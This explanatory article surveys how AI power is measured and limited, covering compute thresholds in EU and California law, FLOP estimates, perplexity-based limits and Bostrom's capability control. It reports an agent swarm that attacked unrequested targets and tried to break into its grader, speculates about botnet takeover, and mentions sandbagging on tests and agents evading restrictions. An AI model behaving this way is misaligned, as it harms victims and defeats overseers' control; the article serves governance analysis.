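# How the Power of AI Systems Is Measured and Limited

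## What an AI system's power consists of

The power of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is what it can bring about in the world. Governments, AI companies and researchers are looking for a common way to measure that power, and for technical means of keeping it within limits that rival developers and countries would accept. The search became more urgent in 2026, as AI began to do a growing share of the work of building its successors. By December, these groups were considering several proposals but had not agreed on a common framework.

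Most of the debate concerns large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and other data and can then answer questions, write software or carry out tasks on a computer. A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. A system is the model together with everything around it, including its instructions, software connections, accounts and users. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

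### One model, three deployments

An AI system's power has three parts. Capability is what the model can do when people prompt and equip it well and test it carefully. Affordances are the tools, permissions, data, money and time that a deployed system has. Reach is how many people, organisations and processes use the system or depend on it.

An imaginary furniture importer pays a few hundred supplier invoices a month. A clerk pastes an invoice into a chat window and asks the model whether the invoice looks right. The model may or may not point out that the bank details differ from last month's. Its output is only text on a screen, so if it fails to flag a forgery, the importer loses money only if the clerk misses the forgery too.

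The importer then connects the same model to its mailbox and its bank account, with authority to pay any invoice up to $5,000. The model is now an agent, a system that acts through tools over many steps. If it misses a forged invoice, the importer can now lose up to $5,000 with no clerk reviewing the payment. The agent can also promise delivery dates to suppliers or forward confidential attachments to strangers. All of this added power comes from affordances, because the model's weights are the same and it would get the same score on a test of reading invoices.

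If ten thousand firms each run one of these agents at once, no single agent gains any new permission. But a fraudster who finds wording that fools one copy has probably found wording that fools them all, because the copies share their weights. One round of forged invoices could then cost the firms 10,000 × $5,000, or $50 million. Human clerks would also make mistakes, but they would make different ones. The firms would also have come to depend on the system, so switching it off would do damage.

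Copies of an AI system can also cooperate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes an incident at its rival OpenAI in which a swarm of agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their work. The economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm that is about as badly behaved but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Quartz reported that an earlier essay of his described millions of very capable systems coordinating at machine speed.

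The three parts combine more like factors in a multiplication than items in a sum, so a highly capable model with no tools and no users brings about very little. Nobody has a formula, though, and the parts overlap. Testers have to give a model tools to find out what it can do, so tools affect capability as well as affordances. Under the workable convention, capability covers what a model does with the tools a competent tester would supply, and affordances cover what a particular deployment provides. An agent with enough skill can also widen its own affordances by earning money or getting around a restriction, so a list of official permissions is a worse guide to the power of a strong model than to that of a weak one.

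Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, separates "power to", the ability to get things done, from "power over", the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. He measures power over people by its degree, its scope (how much of a life it affects) and its concentration (how many people one party holds it over). He notes that shifting each voter by a fraction of one per cent would be trivial for any single voter but could decide an evenly split election, so power of very low degree can matter when it reaches many people. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines power roughly as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal, as money does. Bales attributes "AI empowerment" to AI systems becoming more capable and more numerous, and to people giving them control of economic and military machinery.

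### The system and its owner

An AI system's power differs from the power of the firm or state that owns it. Lazar distinguishes the two by control. If the people who design or deploy a system keep it under effective control, they hold the power and the system is their tool. A system very likely holds power itself when it can substantially affect people, could have done otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. The same product can be both a tool and a holder of power. Lazar considers chat systems such as ChatGPT clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users, but when such a system refuses a request under its maker's rules, he sees a company governing its users through the model.

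Amodei wants the industry and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Dave Karpf's objection, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), concerns the power of the systems' owners. He asks who would do the slowing and whether the industry should police itself. He observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and is preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a market of $30 trillion. A limit on what Anthropic's models can do would leave the company with that money and influence, and might even protect its lead by freezing everyone's position. Competition law, elections and public oversight are the usual remedies for too much power in a firm or a state, and technical limits on AI systems cannot replace them.

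The two kinds of power are connected, most clearly through reach. A rule that lets only a few approved customers use a strong model reduces the model's reach, but it also gives those customers a valuable tool that others lack. Whoever sets such a rule has to weigh the added safety against the advantage those customers gain.

### How developers make and run a model

Developers first pretrain a model by gathering a very large body of data and having the model predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). After each batch of predictions, a training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. Over an enormous number of repetitions, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help it predict. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 OpenAI post, the company's chief scientist Jakub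 Pachocki argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from pretraining and that later techniques mostly harness it. Pretraining uses compute, or processing power, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. Caps on compute limit both pretraining and the many experiments that precede a large training run.

A freshly pretrained model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers make it useful by training it on examples of the behaviour they want and by applying reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores. Many models also work through a problem in a written chain of thought before they answer. Pachocki concedes that this drastically improves capability without improving the model's prediction of text, so a limit based only on pretraining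 would not account for the gain. He adds that newer algorithms can make pretraining and post-training harder to distinguish.

The next stage is running the model, which the industry calls inference. The developer loads the weights onto chips in data centres and runs as many copies as the chips allow, so compute also limits how many agents can work at once. Here, access limits determine who may use the model, and tool restrictions determine what each copy can interact with.

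Developers use their own models to write code and conduct research for the next model, as well as selling access to customers. Full recursive self-improvement would mean AI systems building more capable successors with no human involvement. OpenAI has not reached that point. Pachocki attributes the steep progress of its models in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation, though AI had already made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest ones. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes requiring companies to wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model's training ends before using it for AI research.

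### Yardsticks, proxies, thresholds and levers

A yardstick is any quantity that people use to compare the power of AI systems. Power cannot be measured directly, so most yardsticks are proxies, which are easily measured quantities that stand in for it. Motorcycle licensing similarly uses engine size as a proxy for the danger a rider poses. A threshold is the value of a yardstick at which a duty or limit begins to apply, such as 125 cubic centimetres for learner motorcyclists in Britain. A lever is a technical control that limits what a system can do, who can use it, or how fast developers build stronger systems, much as a restrictor limits a motorcycle engine's output.

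Training compute is used as a proxy for an AI system's capability, capability as a proxy for its power, and power as a proxy for the chance of serious harm, and each step loses some information. The AI Futures Project describes its own suggested limits on compute and on research use as "imperfect proxies" for the real aim of lowering risk. It would still begin with them, because an auditor can verify a share of compute far more easily than a judgement about risk. Companies also have a motive to game any measure that carries consequences. The group expects that some might deliberately make their models underperform on tests, and thinks auditors could probably catch them by retraining the models on the tested tasks and reviewing the companies' research records.

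### From capability control to pacing

The idea of restricting what an AI can do is older than today's models. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more intelligent than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the ways of keeping such an AI safe into two groups. Motivation selection tries to shape the AI's goals. Capability control, according to the EA Forum's summary of the book, tries to prevent bad outcomes by restricting what the AI can do. Bostrom listed four methods of capability control. Boxing places the system in an environment where it cannot cause harm. Incentive methods arrange its circumstances so that it has strong reasons of its own to behave. Stunting reduces its internal abilities. Tripwires automatically detect and react to an attempted escape or transgression. Running an agent on a computer with no internet connection is a form of boxing, and capping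 training compute is a form of stunting. None of the limits now under discussion closely resembles incentive methods.

Bostrom insisted that people put controls in place early. A commentary at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) explains that a superintelligent AI could have such a decisive advantage that nobody could constrain it any longer. *Superintelligence 13*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, includes the complaint that boxing, stunting and tripwires only stall an AI, and that an unconstrained AI from less careful makers would overtake the controlled one. The post likens capability control to slowing down AI research, which helps while people look for a better answer. A developer that limits only its own AI still faces the problem of being overtaken.

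Modest limits entered law in 2023 and 2024, when the United States and the European Union attached duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. An open letter in 2023 went further and called for a pause. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he had changed his mind about slowing down, because models had become worth studying and AI was speeding up its own development.

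The newer word is pacing, which means deliberately moderating when developers build systems above a given capability. It spread through *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement in which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They argued that competition discourages each company and each country from slowing down alone, which is the reading group's difficulty on a larger scale. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* credits the signatories with distinguishing pacing from older terms such as pause and shutdown, and with asking only for the means to intervene, so that people who think it is too early to act could also sign.

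Supporters of pacing disagree somewhat about what it involves. For Amodei, it means that training and technical progress continue while companies get time to make their models safe and outsiders confirm that they have done so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a stop or a pause both infeasible and undesirable. The AI Futures Project defines pacing in almost the same way, but lists a temporary pause on improving frontier models as its first option. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders ask for evolving limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and want developers to prove that their safeguards work before passing each capability threshold.

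All of these plans require the same steps in the same order: measure the systems, set a threshold, intervene when it is reached, and check that everyone complies. The AI Futures Project's proposal for dividing compute includes all four. Evaluators would score frontier models on a common index of capability. Once AI could fully automate software engineering, the government would require companies to spend, say, 70 per cent of their compute on serving outside customers, leaving less for building stronger models. Auditors with nearly as much access as employees would verify how the companies used their compute. The government would then measure the models again and raise or lower the required share.

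## Counting the compute used in training

Lawmakers chose training compute, the total FLOP used to make a model, as their first measure of AI models. Engineers write these large totals as powers of ten, so 10²⁵ is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10²⁶ is ten times as large. Developers estimate the total from either the model's design or the machines that trained it, rather than counting each operation.

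### Two ways to count

An estimate from the model needs two numbers: how many weights (also called parameters) it has, and how many tokens it trained on. For each token, the computer runs through the model once forwards, to predict, and once backwards, to work out the adjustments. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. For 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives

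6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, uses a simple formula based on the numbers of parameters and training tokens to estimate that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A longer calculation that allowed for the extra work of handling very long texts gave 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 7 per cent more. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the active parameters.

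An estimate from the hardware multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their running time and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they actually reach. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose a developer runs 16,000 of them for 65 days, or about 5.6 million seconds. The chips spend much of that time waiting for data or for one another, so assume 40 per cent utilisation:

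16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (5.6 × 10⁶) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This agreement depends on the chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Language-model training usually reaches between 20 and 60 per cent, and the same chips running for the same number of days would perform 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 20 per cent and 5.4 × 10²⁵ at 60 per cent. An outsider who knows the size of a company's data centre, but not how efficiently it runs, is therefore left with a threefold range of estimates.

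The two methods give different results even for models with enough published information to use both. Erben and colleagues report that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 such models. They want developers to submit both figures and regulators to use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which would be within about 20 per cent of each.

Some of the gap arises because the methods cover different work. Hardware records include everything the chips did, which makes it hard to separate training from other jobs on the same chip. The formula covers only the forward and backward passes, so it can leave out most of the compute when a system generates its own training data. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it, so counting only the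 learning would miss more than 99 per cent of the total. Reinforcement learning in language models poses the same problem, because the model has to produce many attempts before it can learn from them.

The European Commission accepts either method of estimating training compute if the developer judges its estimate accurate to within 30 per cent. Developers must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data they discarded, but may leave out failed experiments and safety tests.

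### What the law does with the count

The EU AI Act has the lowest compute threshold that triggers serious duties. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer can argue that the model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its reach. A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose, which brings lighter duties such as technical documentation.

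These duties began in August 2025 without penalties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. Amendments that took effect a week earlier gave makers of high-risk AI systems more time to comply, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that they did not change the duties on general-purpose models.

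California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish safety information about new models and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

California's threshold follows an earlier federal one. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the government any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Britain has no statutory threshold, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers.

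Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, lists 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and 22 more that it cannot rule out. Two of the 33 exceed 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a more speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. The list stops in mid-2025. Epoch AI elsewhere estimates that xAI's later Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest training run it knows of, so at least three models have exceeded California's 10²⁶ threshold.

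All of these totals are minimums. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the coming months. Epoch AI projects that more than 200 models will have been trained with over 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030.

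The count is also imprecise, because most developers no longer publish the figures that either method needs. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. It infers many of the others from test scores, a technique that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models with known compute.

### Why regulators chose it

A regulator that wants to act before a dangerous model is in use has few measurements to choose from. Test scores are available only once the model exists, but compute can be estimated before training because a developer about to start a months-long run has already settled the size of the model, the data and the number of chips. Erben and colleagues think a developer would usually know one to three weeks before the main run begins that it will cross a compute threshold. They also considered a threshold in dollars. At the prices they used,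 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million, but a dollar buys roughly a third more compute each year, so the threshold would need constant revision. Nobody has settled whether salaries and experiments should count toward the cost, either.

Compute is also easier to police than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that chips are physical objects which a seller can refuse to supply, and that a handful of companies dominate their production. They also note that a large training run needs thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity, which a company would struggle to hide.

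Misreporting the size of a run is much easier. The EU, American and British schemes all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and none of the three governments set up an independent technical check. Comparing the two estimates would expose a careless false report, but Erben and colleagues concede that a developer could pass by inventing consistent figures for both. Cloud companies' records would be better evidence, but around 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, and some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider. If a developer used 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reported 0.95 × 10²⁵, the understatement would be smaller than the ordinary gap between two honest estimates. Misreporting compute by a factor of ten is hard, but misreporting it by a third is fairly easy, which matters most for models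 near a threshold.

### Whether more compute means more power

There is good evidence that compute and capability rise together. Erben and colleagues show that, across 231 language models, larger training runs produced better predictions of text, as measured by perplexity. The link between compute and performance on any single task is much weaker. A legal threshold also requires more than a trend, because a fixed number has to keep its meaning for years while developers change their methods.

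Algorithmic progress is the steadiest source of drift, because researchers keep finding better architectures, cleaner data and more efficient training procedures that reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that this requirement halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2023. If that pace has held for the three years since, matching the performance that took 10²⁵ FLOP then would take about 4 × 10²³ now, a reduction by a factor of about 23. The plausible range gives a factor of anywhere from about six to about 150, and testing the estimate at frontier scale would cost more than outside researchers can afford.

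Some models perform better than their training compute suggests. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from scores, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B performed like a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. It was actually trained with 7.9 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, performed like a model trained with 4.6 times its actual compute. Some of the difference is error in the method, but a regulator who relied on compute alone would have misjudged how these models compared with their rivals.

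Efficiency gains distort comparisons less between models of the same age. Developers have mostly used these gains to do larger training runs, so the models trained with the most compute in a given year have tended to be among the most capable. Training compute is therefore more useful for identifying a year's leading models than for marking a constant level of power.

Distillation makes training compute harder to count because a small "student" model trained on the outputs of a large "teacher" benefits from the compute used to train the teacher. Erben and colleagues report a closely related experiment with school-level mathematics problems. Models had previously needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80 per cent on the test. Researchers raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45 to 68 per cent by training it on high-quality synthetic data, which added about 2 per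 cent to its original training compute. Small models trained this way still seem to lack the broad reasoning of large ones, so the result shows only that one skill can improve with little extra compute.

The EU does not count the compute used to train a teacher model towards its student's total. If the teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the student took 3 × 10²⁴, the student stays well below the EU threshold however much it learned from the teacher, unless generating its training data took an enormous amount of compute. Counting the teacher's training would create the opposite problem, because one large model can teach hundreds of small ones, and the teacher's full training compute would be added to each one's total.

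Post-training can also improve a model's capabilities a lot with little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B, the stage that uses examples of good answers, took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1 per cent of pretraining. They also calculate that a later step in training Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama, used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training. In that step, the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, which raised its combined test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Reinforcement learning for reasoning uses more compute. DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the compute budget for its R1 model for post-training, and got a disproportionately large improvement in reasoning.

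Reinforcement learning at that scale at least shows up in the total. But a developer could repeatedly improve one pretrained model using little compute, so that its capability rises while the count barely changes. Erben and colleagues wrote that such a shift would make compute thresholds ineffective. In 2025 they saw no sign of it, but acknowledged that a year earlier they would not have predicted DeepSeek's 20 per cent.

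None of these laws counts the compute a model uses when it runs. A model can write a longer chain of thought, or try a problem hundreds of times and keep the best answer, without adding to its training total. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability which takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons at length or samples many answers. These figures are illustrative, not measured. Epoch AI would not infer the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test scores, because those models gain so much from extra compute when they run.

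Erben and colleagues reply that customers decide how long to run a model, so a threshold for developers should leave out the compute used to run it. That is a reasonable way to divide legal responsibility, but it gives the regulator a poorer guide to what the model can do. A capability that depends on long reasoning is harder to spread across millions of users, though, because someone has to pay for the reasoning on every task, while a developer pays for training once.

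### Watson's weighted score

Watson's *Beyond Compute* proposes keeping training compute as a small part of a broader score. The score has 13 weighted factors. Emergent capabilities and autonomy carry the most weight, at 11 per cent each. Algorithmic efficiency, compute at the time of use and open-source availability get 9 per cent each, and training compute gets 7 per cent. An assessor rates a system on each factor, for example from 0 to 10, multiplies each rating by its weight and adds up the results. On that scale, moving a model from 2 to 10 on training compute would raise its total by 8 × 0.07, or 0.56 points out of 10.

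The list covers nearly everything that the compute count leaves out, but combining the factors into a single score creates problems. Watson does not derive the weights, so a government that cared more about autonomy could double its weight with as much justification. Several factors overlap. For example, a model with more parameters generally takes more compute to train. The list also includes "value alignment", and unless assessors reverse its scale, a model with better values gets a higher score, which makes it look more worrying. Assessors can judge emergent capabilities and deceptiveness only after training, so the score loses the early warning that made compute attractive. A regulator could instead use the 13 factors as a checklist for examining a model, without adding them together.

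### A first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds want them only to help decide which models get closer scrutiny, a smaller role than their critics assume. Erben and colleagues want the count to identify the 10 or 20 most advanced models for regulators to examine properly. Ansari likewise accepts compute as a pre-screen but objects to treating it as a complete system of control. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that compute "should set a floor, not a ceiling". Models trained with a lot of compute would always get a minimum level of scrutiny, and any model, however little compute it used, would get more if tests of dangerous abilities gave cause for concern.

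When a compute threshold catches a model unnecessarily, the examination takes some time and paperwork. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ because the current one catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk and would overwhelm the staff who have to assess them. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, France and Germany also wanted it higher, to ease the burden on local firms. The Commission can change the number itself, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so.

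Missing a dangerous model is a worse mistake, and a better threshold would not prevent it, because a small model can get its abilities from efficient training, from learning from a larger model, or from heavy use of compute after release. The EU can designate models below the threshold, but someone has to find them first, and a regulator with too few staff for the models above the threshold is unlikely to have people to spare for those below it.

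The weaknesses of this measure matter more when it determines what a developer may build. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which would ban training above a fixed amount of compute, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. An early proposal of this type, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), suggested 10²⁴ FLOP and noted that the limit would have to fall as algorithms improved. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, the limit would now have to be about 4 × 10²² FLOP to hold capability at its late-2023 level. The EU presumes that a model is general-purpose only from 10²³ FLOP, so a ban meant for frontier models would now cover models that the EU does not regulate as general-purpose.

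## Scoring how well a model predicts text

A compute limit has to keep falling as algorithms improve, but a limit on how well a finished model predicts text would not, because any gain from cleaner data or a better architecture shows up in the predictions. Developers already track prediction closely. In November 2026, OpenAI published its own figures and proposed perplexity, the usual measure of prediction, as a shared metric for the industry.

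### From probabilities to perplexity

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To score the model, a tester runs it over a text that it did not see in training and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity, which engineers also call the loss, is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

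N is the number of tokens in the text, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the recorded probabilities. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. Lower scores are better for both.

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30. They average 1.15, and e^1.15 is about 3.2. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens each time. Half of the total loss came from the fourth token, which had a probability of 0.1.

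Predicting a text well is equivalent to compressing it well. A program can use the model's probabilities to store the text, with few bits for tokens the model rated likely and many for those it rated unlikely, so a better predictor produces a smaller file. This is why Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as building a compressor.

### OpenAI's scores

Pachocki's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, gives log-perplexity scores for OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onwards. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's internal code, which the company held out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table converts his approximate scores, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. The third column gives the geometric average of the probabilities each model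 gave to the correct tokens.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| The model behind the mathematics results | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open problems |
| Next range | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | New abilities, which he cannot name |

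OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year. Pachocki writes that groundbreaking results began to arrive one after another when it upgraded to a model that scored about 0.76. He thinks pretraining research could see similar breakthroughs as soon as 2027. It depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but its researchers have often missed simple ideas for years.

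The differences between these scores look small, but their apparent size depends on how they are expressed. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 shrinks the compressed file by about 16 per cent. Over a passage of 1,000 tokens, the same improvement makes the model's probability for the exact text e^150 times higher, roughly a one followed by 65 zeros. Neither figure measures how much more the better model can do, so the relationship between score and ability has to be found by observation.

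### The case for perplexity over benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it can only reveal abilities that somebody thought to include. Pachocki attributes new abilities mainly to pretraining, so he thinks progress in pretraining gives better warning of the next unexpected ability. He adds that benchmarks suited to one generation of models are of little use for the next, while his company has tracked perplexity in much the same way across generations. A limit based on perplexity would also work no matter how much of the research AI systems were doing.

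The best experimental support comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of different sizes on different amounts of data. Models with the same pretraining loss performed the same on a range of tasks, and on some tasks, models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a particular value. This is the pattern Pachocki describes. But Du and colleagues kept the body of data, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the architecture fixed, while models from rival companies differ in all three.

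Companies also prefer loss for practical reasons. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a model the company built from scratch, explains why its pretraining team relies on nearly 40 private tests of this kind. The tests take little compute because the model only predicts a given text and does not write long answers. They are also less sensitive to formatting. One well-known mathematics benchmark requires the model to put its answer inside a particular typesetting command, so a model can fail because it does not know the command. In a prediction test, the model always continues from the correct text so far, so one mistake does not carry over into later predictions.

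Microsoft AI used four of these tests to compare six base models, meaning models that have had no post-training. The models came from Microsoft, Google and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. The tests covered Microsoft's own code, questions and answers, science and mathematics, and the models ranked in the same order on all four. This is good evidence that prediction scores measure something general about a model.

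The score still depends heavily on the test text. Microsoft's newest model in that comparison scored 0.244 bits per byte (a unit explained below) on code and 0.442 on questions and answers. A numerical limit would also have to specify the text. Pachocki concedes that predicting code is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. By the same reasoning, a company could train a strong general model on little code and get a weak score on OpenAI's test. Microsoft's researchers avoid relying on a single text by taking a weighted average of their tests, with half the weight on coding. The weights reflect their own priorities, and a regulator would have to choose others.

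### What the score leaves out

GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score on OpenAI's graph, although they are almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. His one exception is GPT-4.5, a larger model.

Those gains were large. Simon Willison, a software developer who reviews new models on his weblog, noted that GPT-5.2 scored 70.9 per cent on GDPval, a benchmark of professional office work, against 38.8 per cent for GPT-5. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles, it scored 52.9 per cent against 17.6 per cent for GPT-5.1 Thinking. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI had chosen to scale up post-training on a smaller model. If governments in 2023 had set a limit a little below GPT-4's log-perplexity, GPT-5.2 might never have reached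 it, even with these gains.

Pachocki lists this weakness himself. Even if he is right that post-training mostly draws out abilities a model gained in pretraining, that is little help to a regulator. If the abilities that OpenAI drew out of its models between 2023 and 2025 were already latent in a model like GPT-4, the model's perplexity score didn't show how much more could be drawn out. OpenAI proposes limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and the others are needed mainly because of this gap.

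Mowshowitz also questions whether the better score explains the mathematical breakthroughs, though he accepts that they arrived with the model that scored 0.76. Nearly everything about these models improves over time, so the score and the mathematics could both have improved without one causing the other. The experiment by Du and colleagues partly answers this, since their models reached the same loss in different ways and still performed alike. But it did not test anything like research mathematics, or whether a particular score would bring a particular ability in a new model.

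Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score in OpenAI's series. Pachocki agrees that this was not clear in advance, and says OpenAI may not yet be testing for the abilities that emerge at 0.68 to 0.70. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a precaution against unknown abilities. Keeping a specific ability, such as hacking, below some level would require testing for it directly.

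PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low perplexity score does not prove that a model is accurate. If a test text repeats a common misconception, a model that expects the misconception gets a better score than one that expects the truth.

The unknown floor is harder to deal with. No model can reach a log-perplexity of zero, because nobody could predict every token of a real text with certainty. How low a perfect predictor could get is unknown. Microsoft AI describes the relation between loss and training compute with a formula that includes such a floor:

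loss = A × C^(−α) + E

C is the compute, E is the floor, and A and α are numbers that researchers fit to their own training runs. The compute needed for a given drop in loss depends on the floor. Suppose α is 0.2 and loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70. If the floor is 0.40, the loss that a developer can still remove shrinks from 0.36 to 0.30, which takes about 2.5 times as much compute. If the floor is 0.60, it shrinks from 0.16 to 0.10, which takes more than ten times as much. These values are invented, but they illustrate Pachocki's warning that smaller gains in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. Limits set at equal intervals, such as 0.76, 0.70 and 0.64, would allow a bigger leap at each step.

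The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph, a long stretch with little progress followed by a steep fall in 2026, is an artifact of how OpenAI measured. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of data for testing. A small test makes every score less precise. Much of that error cancels when all the models are tested on the same text, so the order of the models is probably more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. Researchers who reuse the same test for years may also gradually favour designs that happen to suit it.

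### The tokenizer problem

Companies split text into tokens differently, and log-perplexity is an average per token. Take a text of 1,000 bytes, where a byte is the storage needed for one ordinary English letter. Two companies' models predict it equally well overall, each with a total loss of 190 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). The first company's tokenizer splits the text into 250 tokens and the second's into 200:

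190 ÷ 250 = 0.76

190 ÷ 200 = 0.95

On OpenAI's scale, the first model would seem ready for breakthroughs in mathematics, and the second would fall between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The difference comes entirely from the number of tokens.

The usual remedy is to divide by bytes, since the text has the same number of bytes however a company splits it. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion: multiply the log-perplexity by the number of tokens per byte, then divide by ln 2 (about 0.693) to turn nats into bits. For the two models this gives

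0.76 × 0.25 ÷ 0.693 = 0.27

0.95 × 0.20 ÷ 0.693 = 0.27

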